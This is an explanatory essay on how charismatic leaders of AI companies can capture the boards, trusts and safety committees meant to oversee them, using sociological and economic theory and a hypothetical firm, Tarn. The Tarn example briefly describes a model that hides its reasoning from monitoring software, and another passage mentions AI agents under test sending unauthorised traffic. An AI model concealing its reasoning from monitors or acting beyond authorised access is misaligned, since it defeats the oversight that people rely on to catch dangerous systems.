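# How Charismatic Leaders Can Capture AI Safety Oversight

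## What it means for a leader to capture AI safety oversight

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems have set up boards, trusts and committees with the formal power to overrule the person in charge when safety is at stake. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used that power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after what TIME described as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. By then, most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

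The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but that was not enough. Other boards may never try, because the directors trust the leader too much, know too little, or can see the harm a fight would do. "Capture" covers both situations. The oversight body keeps its formal powers but in practice cannot or will not use them against the leader it is supposed to check.

### The bodies and how they fit together

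Every corporation has a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Directors also often receive part of their pay in shares. These rights and the share-based pay push a board towards the stockholders' financial interests. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about harm to people who hold no shares, so they changed several parts of the usual arrangement.

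One change is to the directors' legal duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this duty gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", since he knew of no way for the public to sue over it. Shareholders with a large enough holding can sue, but courts defer heavily to directors on how to strike the balance, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The legal form therefore protects a board that wants to put safety first, but does not make a board want to do so.

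A second change concerns who picks the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation owned only 26% of the company when OpenAI's *Our structure* set out the new arrangement in October 2025, but it has control through a special class of stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) protects this stock by requiring advance notice of any attempt to weaken it. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its board owes its duties to the charitable purpose, and usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

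Anthropic gave a similar job to a mission trust, a separate legal body whose trustees hold special shares and use them to elect directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that by the time of the company's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Under the trust's 2023 design, however, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call this a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

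Boards meet a few times a year and cannot follow every model, so some hand the work to a safety committee that reviews how the company tests and releases its systems. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the commercial company. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, under a commitment listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

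Those thresholds come from a safety framework, a company's written rules on which dangers it tests for, which safeguards must follow, and who decides whether to release a model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) now requires developers of the most powerful models to publish one if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

In rough outline, OpenAI staff test a new model, and an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can step in, and the Foundation can replace the directors who employ the chief executive. Most companies have fewer layers of oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, found oversight by a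 board-level risk committee at only three and concluded that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over release decisions.

### Capture and three things that resemble it

An oversight body is a board, trust or committee with a stated power to question, stop or remove the company's leader. That power is formal authority, the right under law or company rules to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right to make it. A leader has captured the body when real authority has moved to the leader and the body keeps only formal authority.

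Organisation theorists have long known that institutions adopt structures that earn them legitimacy and then operate as if those structures weren't there. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI companies, where a committee may have no influence, or the company may routinely set aside a binding policy. Capture is the narrower case in which the leader whom the structure was supposed to restrain benefits from its weakness.

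Lawful control through votes can look much like capture from outside, but a founder who owns most of the votes has no need to capture anything. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the voting power at Anthropic through an entity that owns a single special share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this arrangement with those of other founders. One may dislike such a structure, but it is disclosed to investors, and founders who outvote the other shareholders are using a right they openly hold. It would be capture if Anthropic's trustees became unwilling to appoint directors who would stand up to the chief executive, even though the prospectus would look no different.

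Honest persuasion is harder to distinguish from capture, since a chief executive who talks a committee out of a delay may be right. The difference is whether the members could have decided otherwise, which depends on whether they had evidence from anyone besides the executive and whether a refusal would have held. A committee that agrees with the executive nine times in ten may still be providing real oversight if it refuses the tenth time and the refusal takes effect.

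A whole company can also drift towards profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described this "amoral drift" in listed companies, where a board that forgoes profit for a social purpose invites a takeover by someone who will not, so it gives up the purpose first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders" rather than shareholders. These are the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in an AI company's future profits. This mechanism does not depend on who the leader is. One way to tell the two causes apart is to imagine replacing the chief executive with a competent stranger. If the board would then start questioning the releases it had been approving, the cause was the leader rather than money. The two are seldom this easy to separate in real cases. Staff who own shares may follow a leader out of both devotion and self-interest,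 and the 2023 revolt at OpenAI fits either explanation.

### What an oversight body needs in order to act

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that control over an AI company requires identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. Time can count as part of information, because a warning that arrives after the release is of little use to a committee. The 2023 episode points to a fourth requirement, the means to survive the consequences of acting. Whatever a company calls its committees, one can check whether their members have those means, along with timely information, formal authority and independence from the person under scrutiny.

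Overseers need information first, because they cannot object to a problem they have not heard of. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports that when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. The dynamics behind the decision remain in dispute. Overseers can lack information even when nobody deceives them. In May 2026 OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but they grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. A committee that hears only from management can know no more than management has understood. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has a right to everything the commercial company's board regularly receives, but this excludes whatever executives never pass up to that board. The committee can also demand reports, but its members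 have to know what to ask for.

Formal authority is the easiest of the four to check, and many bodies lack it. An advisory panel that can only recommend, or an outside evaluator who can only look and warn, is weak by design, so a leader has no authority there to capture. Sometimes even specialists find it unclear whether a body has formal authority. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust exercises its power by choosing directors, so its influence over any particular release is indirect.

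NASA offers a demanding model of independence. Where a software failure could kill astronauts, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the code. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. That test covers money and appointments but not gratitude, friendship or admiration. A recruiter quoted by The Irish Times recalled a founder who wanted directors to be "mostly decent people" who would not make the job more difficult. A board chosen that way could pass every legal test of independence.

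Fourth, overseers need to be able to use their legal powers without risking the organization's collapse, which OpenAI's directors could not do. Fried and Reiter report that about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the board had insisted on removing Sam Altman, it might have had no company left to govern. An exit threat like this, in which staff, investors or partners are likely to leave if the leader does, makes a legal power too damaging to use.

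Factors other than a leader's charisma can also make it more damaging for a board to act. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, divestments and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 it gave the licensee everything needed to keep selling there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of a mission can be "worse than useless". This complicates any charge of capture, because a board that holds back may have judged correctly that acting would wreck what it is trying to protect. To tell whether its restraint is a sign of capture, one has to know why acting would have been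 so damaging and who helped make it so.

### Three routes of influence

A leader can weaken these needs through soft power, control of resources and public narrative. At Tarn, a hypothetical company, the founder and chief executive, Okell, wants to release a model next month, and a three-person safety committee has the right to stop her.

Soft power means getting others to want what one wants through attraction and loyalty rather than orders or payment. A tester at Tarn finds that the model sometimes hides its reasoning from the monitoring software. He joined the company because of Okell, so he takes the result to her instead of the committee and accepts her view that the next version will fix it. The committee doesn't learn of the problem from him. Two of its members also consider Okell the best judge of risk in the industry, themselves included, so they no longer judge independently, even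 though no one asked them to defer to her.

Okell also controls resources. She allots computing time, sets bonuses and decides whether the committee gets its own staff. Sociologists call this resource dependence, in which one party gains power over another by controlling something the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The third member, who has doubts, asks for a second round of tests, but the only team able to run them is busy for six weeks on work that Okell has put first. Meanwhile, a share sale that would make much of the staff rich depends on investors who have said they are backing her personally. A public quarrel could sink the sale and lead most of the staff to quit, so it has also become riskier for the committee to act.

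Okell has also shaped the public narrative, telling journalists for years that Tarn is the careful laboratory and that she is the reason. If the third member forces a halt, customers and employees will see an attack on the one person they trust to be careful. The same story makes outsiders less likely to ask questions, which removes another source of information. The third member votes yes. The minutes record a unanimous approval, the committee's right to stop a release is unchanged, and nobody has lied or broken a rule.

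Okell is charismatic in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, meaning that people obey her because they believe she has exceptional qualities, rather than because of rules or custom. Charisma in this sense depends on the followers as well as the leader, so the same person can have it with engineers but not with bankers, and can lose it in a week. Calling a leader charismatic also implies nothing about her character, since a scrupulous leader may capture a committee without intending to and a scheming one may fail. Capture doesn't always require charisma, because money alone is enough to make some boards ineffective.

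### Kinds of evidence

Capture is hard to observe, because a captured committee and a satisfied one both approve releases. Outsiders see little of what happens between those approvals, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would be better evidence than a list of the committee's powers. Without such figures, one has to rely on evidence of very uneven strength. When a claim concerns a living person, it matters a good deal whether a witness made it under oath, a reporter got it from unnamed sources, or the person has denied it.

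| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Sociological theory | Why people follow a leader against the rules, and what ends it | Gives no rate at which this happens in companies |
| Economic models | When a rational board keeps a leader it could dismiss | The result depends on the assumptions |
| Experiments | Whether charisma or group pressure causes people to obey or stay silent | Volunteers risk far less than directors do |
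| Statistics on companies | Whether powerful chief executives and compliant boards go with worse results | Cause and effect are hard to separate, and few of the firms build AI |
| Court findings on founder-led firms | What directors knew and did, tested by opposing lawyers | Cases reach court mostly after something has gone wrong |
| The sworn record on OpenAI | First-hand accounts from inside a leading AI company | One company, and witnesses with interests of their own |
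| Governing documents | Who holds formal authority | Silent on whether anyone would dare to use it |
| Scenario analysis | How capture could end in serious harm | A plausible path is not a probability |

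## What sociology says about how leaders escape control

Leaders escaped the control of the people meant to check them long before AI companies existed. Twentieth-century sociologists and political scientists developed several explanations for this, drawing on cases as different as war heroes, a socialist party and a dam-building agency. The explanations overlap, but they trace the leader's power to different sources: the followers' belief, the daily running of a large organisation, control over something scarce, or the choice of what people argue about. They also lead to different predictions about what one would find inside an AI company whose oversight body had stopped working.

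### Charisma against the rulebook

Habit, affection and pay all help explain why people obey commands. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) argued that those in authority never rely on these alone. They also cultivate a belief that their authority is legitimate, and Weber distinguished three grounds for that belief. Under legal authority, people obey rules and whoever holds office under them. Under traditional authority, they obey the person whom custom has placed over them. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader because they believe the leader has exceptional qualities.

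A board's power to dismiss a chief executive rests entirely on legal authority. It works as long as staff think they owe obedience to the office and will therefore take orders from whoever the board appoints. Staff who obey the person may not follow a replacement. Weber called charismatic authority "foreign to all rules". A rule applies in the same way to whoever holds the job, so followers who accepted that a rule could overrule their leader would be conceding that the leader's authority came from the rule. In its pure form, charismatic authority therefore gives nobody a fixed area of responsibility. The leader decides each case afresh and steps in wherever a subordinate seems unable to do the job.

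Followers at first recognise a leader's charisma freely, in response to some proof, originally a miracle. Recognition then becomes a duty. Weber observed that elective kings and military leaders have always treated people who ignored them as failing in a duty, even when joining the campaign was formally voluntary. This is awkward for an oversight body, because followers will see a director's vote against a charismatic leader as a breach of faith even if she is doing what the law expects of her.

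Weber's examples of charismatic leaders include prophets, Napoleon with his plebiscites, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. Weber thought Smith may have been a swindler, but this made no difference to the analysis. A charismatic leader who fails for long to benefit the followers will probably lose them. In China, people took a drought or a flood as a sign that the emperor had lost the favour of heaven, and such a disaster could force him to do public penance or even abdicate. At an AI company, successful models and rising valuations would serve as proof of the leader's charisma, so a safety committee would probably have more real authority after a botched launch than after a triumph, even if its formal powers were the same.

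*Charisma, Routinization of*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes Weber's view that purely charismatic relationships "cannot remain stable" and must become traditional, rule-bound or some mixture. A safety framework could be part of this change if it turns one person's judgement into tests that others can apply and that bind the founder too. But a framework that leaves the final decision to the chief executive may only formalise the founder's personal authority.

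Weber's account of charisma may still apply to companies whose staff hold valuable shares. He thought that purely charismatic leaders and their followers despise routine earning, but he allowed that heroic warriors and their followers seek booty, and a lucrative share sale is arguably closer to booty than to a salary. He also warned that people fake loyalty for opportunistic reasons, so a petition signed by nearly the whole staff doesn't prove devotion. Seeing who stays when a rival offers better pay would be more informative.

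A more serious objection is that observers tend to find charisma only in leaders who have already succeeded. The encyclopaedia entry *charismatic authority* on doc.surf summarises this faulty reasoning as "if effective, therefore charismatic", which no evidence could refute. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a defence of Weber, offers one reply by treating charisma as a status that followers confer on a leader rather than as personal magnetism. On that reading, a researcher could ask staff in advance whom they would follow if the leader and the board disagreed, then see what they do. Others treat charisma as a signal that a leader sends through values, symbols and emotions, which experimenters can vary and measure. Either approach makes the idea testable, but neither validates a judgement about a founder's charisma made after the founder succeeded.

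### How leaders become indispensable

Giving authority to a group instead of a person may not prevent one member from dominating. In the introduction to the English edition of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons notes a strong tendency for one member of any board or committee to become at least the first among equals. British prime ministers, for example, came to overshadow the cabinet colleagues whom they appoint and dismiss. Robert Michels, a younger associate of Weber's, had already made the stronger claim that a few leaders come to dominate every organisation, even one founded on equality.

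Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party, which Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes as the world's first million-strong socialist party. He was an active member from 1902 to 1907. The party's members elected their officials and could in theory remove them at any time, but hardly ever did. Michels explains why in *Oligarchy* (1970), a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*.

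Ten thousand people cannot debate every question, so they choose delegates. As the work grows and splits into specialities, the members can no longer follow it and must rely on summary reports. Michels called their control at this point "purely fictitious", although nobody has changed a rule. Meanwhile the delegates learn about budgets, law and parliamentary procedure, and after some years no one else can do their jobs. They can also surround a simple question with technicalities only they understand. Michels added that this puts them beyond control whether they act in good faith or bad.

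Money, publicity and gratitude strengthen party leaders' position. Once a party has funds, its leaders can appoint people to paid jobs, as New World Encyclopedia's *Robert Michels* explains. They also run the party newspapers and use them to build their own fame and attack their opponents. Members feel grateful to leaders who went to prison or into exile for the cause, so voting them out would seem like a betrayal.

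Michels thought that leaders drew their power mainly from being indispensable, and he noticed that they renew it by offering to resign. In 1864 a member named Vahlteich proposed a change to the rules of the General Association of German Workers. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the association to protect him from such friction or do without him, and it expelled Vahlteich. Bismarck repeatedly offered his resignation to Emperor William I, knowing that the old man could not run the empire himself. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian chamber resigned after a quarrel with members of their own party over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

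An offer to resign forces everyone to imagine the organisation without its leader, though it looks like submission. Michels held that it has this effect even when the leader makes it sincerely, to spare the organisation a quarrel. A chief executive who tells the board in good faith to find someone else if it has lost confidence may therefore make the board less able to replace them.

The argument about numbers doesn't apply to companies, because a board of seven can easily meet in one room. But directors who meet a few times a year also rely on summaries, so the argument about knowledge still applies, as does the one about the difficulty of finding a replacement.

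Michels summed up his conclusion, now known as the iron law of oligarchy, as "Who says organization, says oligarchy". The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties competed for its offices for decades, and sitting presidents lost elections. Printers had clubs and friendships outside the leaders' control, and the opposition could reach members through its own channels. Officers also earned little more than skilled printers, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without losing much income.

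The German Greens were less successful at resisting oligarchy. According to the blog article *Robert Michels, the sociologist who devised the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (A Medley of Potpourri, 2019), the party began with no permanent offices and let anyone remove an official, then adopted conventional structures as it grew and had to win elections. Jacobin's weaker claim of "at least a tendency" towards domination by professionals fits both cases better than a law does. The printers' case is also more useful than the law to anyone designing oversight, because it suggests conditions they could copy. Safety staff and directors need ways to talk to one another that the leader doesn't run, and they need to be able to lose a dispute without ending their careers.

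Michels admitted that leaders do fall, but mostly to rival leaders and seldom to the members acting alone. If he was right, a board with a credible successor ready will dismiss a leader far more easily than a board with only a good case for dismissal.

### What happens when critics join

Leaders can also deal with opponents by giving them a role. When the German party's leaders found that they couldn't suppress a movement of young socialists, they took charge of it. The new central committee had four members from the party executive, four from the trade unions and four from the young socialists, so the other members could outvote the young socialists two to one.

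Philip Selznick called this kind of manoeuvre co-optation and developed a fuller theory of it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). An organisation co-opts when it brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. (The term "co-opted director" is narrower and covers any board member appointed after the current chief executive took office.) Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate power and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. The agency promised to work through local institutions, and Selznick found that it did so in two very different ways.

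In formal co-optation, outsiders get a visible role but little power. The TVA drew farmers into local associations that helped run its fertiliser demonstrations. This spread the work and made the programme look democratic, while agricultural officials still made the important decisions. In informal co-optation, outsiders get power without a visible role. The region's agricultural colleges and their ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, had political support that the new agency needed. The TVA let the colleges run its farm programme, and they used their position to shape policy well beyond that programme. The agency dropped its plan to buy wide protective strips of land around its reservoirs. It also sided with the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies, including one that helped poorer farmers.

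Bringing critics inside an organisation can tame them or give them real influence, and much depends on how independent of it they remain. The Farm Bureau could have managed without the TVA, but the fertiliser associations had little purpose apart from it. Suppose an AI company appoints a prominent safety critic to its board. If the critic keeps an outside income, some staff and the freedom to speak publicly, the company's decisions should move towards the positions the critic held before joining. If the critic has none of these, the public objections should stop and the company's decisions should stay as they were. This is one of the easier predictions to check because the date of the appointment is public.

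*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, stresses open conflict and ruthless domination much more than accommodation. This limits how far one can generalise from Selznick's account of one agency, though it doesn't show that co-optation never works as he described. A harder problem in applying the idea is that a critic who softens after joining a company may simply have learned something. It helps to ask what evidence changed the critic's mind and whether people outside the company also find it persuasive.

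### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a general account that also explains why the Farm Bureau did so much better than the farmers' associations. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. Power belongs to a relation between two parties, and it has a simple basis:

**A's power over B = B's dependence on A**

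B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only A, so A needs B less. Emerson expected A to slowly dominate A and B's games, even if none of the children understood why.

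Emerson left the exact formula to experiment, but a crude one illustrates the logic. A party's dependence is a score for how much it wants something, divided by the number of places where it can get it. At Tarn, the hypothetical company, the safety committee wants reliable test results (4), and only the engineers under the founder, Okell, can supply them, so its dependence on her is 4 ÷ 1 = 4. Okell wants a safety committee's consent to release her work (also 4), but she could get it at Tarn or by taking her team to a rival with a more relaxed committee. Her dependence is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so she has twice as much power over the committee as it has over her. He identified four ways such a relation can return to balance.

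| Way of rebalancing | At Tarn | Okell's power over the committee | The committee's power over Okell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | | 4 | 2 |
| The weaker side wants less | The committee loses interest in test results | 2 | 2 |
| The weaker side finds another source | An outside laboratory can also run the tests | 2 | 2 |
| The stronger side wants more | The committee's approval becomes an honour that Okell prizes twice as much | 4 | 4 |
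| The stronger side loses its alternative | Rival committees agree not to approve what Tarn's has refused | 4 | 4 |

All four restore balance, but not all of them produce oversight. A committee that has stopped caring about test results no longer depends on Okell, but it can't provide useful oversight either. Emerson also described cost reduction, in which the imbalance remains but the weaker side changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. A committee that keeps approving releases against its judgement may come to feel that its old standards were fussy, and its members would sincerely deny that anyone had pressured them.

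Emerson gave a numerical example of a group that values its five members at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. All five are equally keen to belong, but the more valued members have better alternatives, so dependence on the group rises from 1 for the most valued member to 5 for the least. The most valued member therefore has an advantage of 4 over the group and will be the first to leave. Groups keep such people by giving them status until each depends equally on the other. Companies do this with titles, shares and board seats, but a board seat also gives a chief executive formal authority over the body that is supposed to oversee them.

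Emerson's theory also explains how a legal right can fail. In this theory, formal authority is power backed by a coalition. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but most of the staff sided with him.

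Emerson reported two experiments in which people conformed more when they had invested more in a group, and less when other groups accepted them. This suggests that directors with standing and friendships elsewhere will dissent more readily, though boards differ greatly from experimental groups.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the same idea to whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Jaquette names Emerson's paper as the basis of their theory in a set of lecture slides, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*. An organisation that depends on an outsider for something vital can look for other suppliers, merge with the outsider, or co-opt it by giving it a seat on the board.

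An organization's dependence on outsiders also changes who has power inside it. In earlier research at a large American state university, Salancik and Pfeffer found that departments that brought in more outside grants had more power and used it to get a larger share of the university's own budget. An AI company depends on investors and cloud providers for enormous amounts of capital and computing power. If the chief executive personally holds those relationships, the board comes to depend on the chief executive. One could check who negotiates the big deals, and whether any contract lets a partner withdraw if a named person leaves.

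The dependence is mutual. An investor with billions in a company can't easily leave, so a threat to follow a dismissed leader may be partly bluff. Economists have formally modeled this kind of bargaining. Sociologists add that, because the threat works best when nobody tests it, the directors may never find out whether it was real.

### Issues that never reach a vote

One way to find out who has power is to see who wins disagreements. Robert Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported in *Who Governs?* (1961) that different groups prevailed on different issues, so no single elite ran the city. Applying his method to an AI company would mean counting the votes that the chief executive lost.

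Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) that being able to punish someone isn't the same as having power over them. A threat works only on someone who understands the demand, regards the penalty as a loss, would rather comply than suffer it, and believes the threat is real. A president who threatens to campaign against a congressman gets nowhere if the attack would help the congressman win. A board's threat to dismiss its chief executive can likewise fail if the executive would have a better-funded job within days, or doubts that the directors would carry it out.

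They also argued that power can keep a disagreement from reaching the people who would decide it. They called this nondecision-making, or confining decisions to "safe" issues. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, first published in 1974, quotes their later list of ways to stop a demand: suffocate it before anyone voices it, keep it covert, kill it before it reaches the deciding body, or wreck it when the time comes to carry it out. At Tarn, the voting record would look harmonious if a tester never wrote up a worrying result or mentioned it only to friends, if an assistant left it off the agenda, or if the committee ordered a fix that no engineer had time to make.

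A record of agreement can also mean that the committee has power over the leader. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like, for example, wins every vote without having any power over Congress. Similarly, a chief executive who presents only models that the committee is sure to approve may be under very effective control. A 100% approval rate is therefore consistent with either a captured committee or one that the leader fears. Telling them apart requires looking at what happened before the vote, including the releases that the leader delayed or withdrew because the committee might object.

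The philosopher and sociologist Steven Lukes questioned Bachrach and Baratz's assumption that someone always has a grievance. He asked whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to give other people the desires you want them to have, so that no grievance arises. One of his main illustrations came from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel towns. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, which for years hardly had to enter the debate because its reputation kept the issue from coming up.

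Nelson Polsby, a political scientist of Dahl's school, raised the standard objection. If an observer may decide what people's "real" interests are, anyone who disagrees with the observer can be dismissed as deluded, and no evidence could prove the theory wrong. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. His answer is only partly convincing for whole social classes, since people dispute what would count as evidence. The idea is easier to test on an oversight body because it has a written mandate. An observer can compare the questions the directors ask with the questions their mandate requires, without guessing at the directors' true desires.

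Comparing what committee members say on the record with what they say in confidence can also roughly separate belief from fear. The political scientist James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and peasants, argued that people who seem to accept their place often dissent constantly in private. If members support a release on the record but criticise it in confidence, they still want what they wanted before, and something other than belief is keeping them quiet. If they say the same thing in both settings, either they have absorbed the leader's view or the leader has a good argument, and telling which again requires comparing their conduct with the mandate.

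Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations, coined the term soft power around 1990 for a country's ability to influence others through attraction. The United States, for example, often got its way during the Cold War because people abroad admired its culture and political values. Nye also stressed that attraction depends on the audience and on being believed.

A company's public narrative can work in the same way, and it helps a leader at each of the levels that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes described. As at Tarn, it makes winning a vote against the leader damaging. When everyone at the company believes it is the safest in the industry, a proposal to slow down sounds odd, and people hesitate to put it on an agenda. The narrative also attracts engineers and directors who admire the leader's account of the future. They already want much of what the leader wants, so nobody has to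 persuade them.

The narrative also constrains the leader. A founder who has publicly promised caution for years loses credibility by abandoning it, and critics can quote the earlier promises. An oversight body's response when the leader's account of the dangers changes could help show whether its members think for themselves. If they do, they should ask what new evidence led to the change.

### Predictions to check in an AI company

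Courts and official investigators are better placed than academics to test these predictions, because they can demand minutes, emails and contracts. One confirmed prediction is only weak evidence that a leader has escaped control, because a competent and trusted leader would produce some of the same patterns.

| Idea | What one would expect to find under capture | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
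| Charismatic authority | Exceptions to the safety framework cluster around launches that the leader personally backs, and overseers gain ground only after failures | The company applies its rules to the leader's favourite projects in good times and bad |
| Indispensability | The board makes concessions after the leader offers to resign or talks of leaving | The board holds its position and has a credible successor ready |
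| Co-optation | A critic's public objections stop after the appointment, and the company's decisions stay the same | Decisions move towards positions the critic held before joining |
| Dependence between people | A committee delays or refuses more releases once it has its own testers and budget | Its decisions stay the same after it gains independent resources |
| Dependence on outside resources | Partners threaten to withdraw when the leader's job is at risk, above all where the leader alone deals with them | Partners accept a successor on the same terms |
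| Agenda control | Serious test results appear in staff files but not in the committee's papers | The papers match the files, and the leader withdraws or delays releases that the committee might refuse |
| Shaping of wants, including public narrative | Overseers adopt the leader's new account of the risks without new evidence, in private as well as in public | Overseers change their views when the evidence changes, and can say which evidence it was |

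## Economic models of boards that can dismiss a leader but do not

Economists have shown that a board may leave a leader in charge even if its directors have no admiration for the leader and want only the best result for the company or its mission. Their models are simplified situations in which each person acts on what they know and want. The directors in these models have the authority to overrule or replace the chief executive, but they hold back because they know less than the chief executive does or because they would lose too much by acting.

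### A board that knows less than the manager

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole asked when someone with the right to decide ends up approving whatever a subordinate proposes. Their first example is a board and its management.

In the model, a manager looks through several projects that seem identical until someone studies them. At least one would turn out very badly for the manager and at least one for the board, so neither will pick one at random. The board learns the truth about the projects with probability E, and the manager with probability e. If the board learns the truth, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager learns it, he proposes his favourite and the board approves, because it can't find a better one itself and his aims partly match its own. If neither learns it, no project is chosen.

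The manager therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose part-time directors have a 20% chance of learning what they need (E = 0.2) and a full-time chief executive has a 90% chance (e = 0.9). The board then decides in 20% of cases, the chief executive decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the remaining 8% produce no project. The chief executive makes most of the decisions even though the board has the right to overrule any of them and nobody has deceived it.

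The board's loss depends on congruence (α), the share of its best possible result that it gets on average when the manager chooses. If α is 0.5, the board in the example gets 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 56% of what it could have had, and if α is 0.9, it gets 85%.

Congruence also affects whether the board investigates. Learning the truth improves the board's result by 1 − αe, which is 55% of the best possible result when α is 0.5 and 19% when α is 0.9. Directors who trust a leader's aims therefore have about a third as much reason to check. Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed and known, but real directors have to estimate it, partly from the leader's own account. If a charismatic founder persuades them that α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, they will underestimate the value of checking and do too little of it.

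The manager's real authority also grows when the board has too much to supervise or too little time to decide. Pay for results increases it too, because it makes the manager search harder and gives the board less reason to check. A chief executive who has a large bonus at stake and wants to release an AI model before a rival does would gain authority from both the bonus and the time pressure.

A board that seldom rejects a manager's proposals may still be acting sensibly. A manager who expects the board to overrule him has less reason to study projects, so closer supervision can lead to fewer good proposals. A board may also know enough to object but save its objections for important matters, to encourage the manager's initiative.

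For AI safety, the model's most questionable assumption is that the manager's proposal is never worse for the board than doing nothing. Releasing a dangerous AI system could be far worse. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that, in this kind of case, an uninformed board can refuse everything until the manager produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. An uninformed safety committee is therefore not necessarily powerless, but it must be able to verify the evidence. Otherwise, it must still decide whether to trust the person who supplied it.

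### Why a stricter board may hear less

In the same model, the manager can also choose whether to help the board learn. He benefits from a better-informed board only if the board's favourite project suits him well enough. If he has a 90% chance of learning the truth himself, the board's favourite would have to give him more than 90% of what he would get from his own favourite. Otherwise he does better by keeping quiet and hoping the board approves his proposal.

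*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who wants advice from the board that supervises him. The more he tells the directors, the better they can advise him, but the more closely they can supervise him. An independent board supervises more strictly, so he may tell it less.

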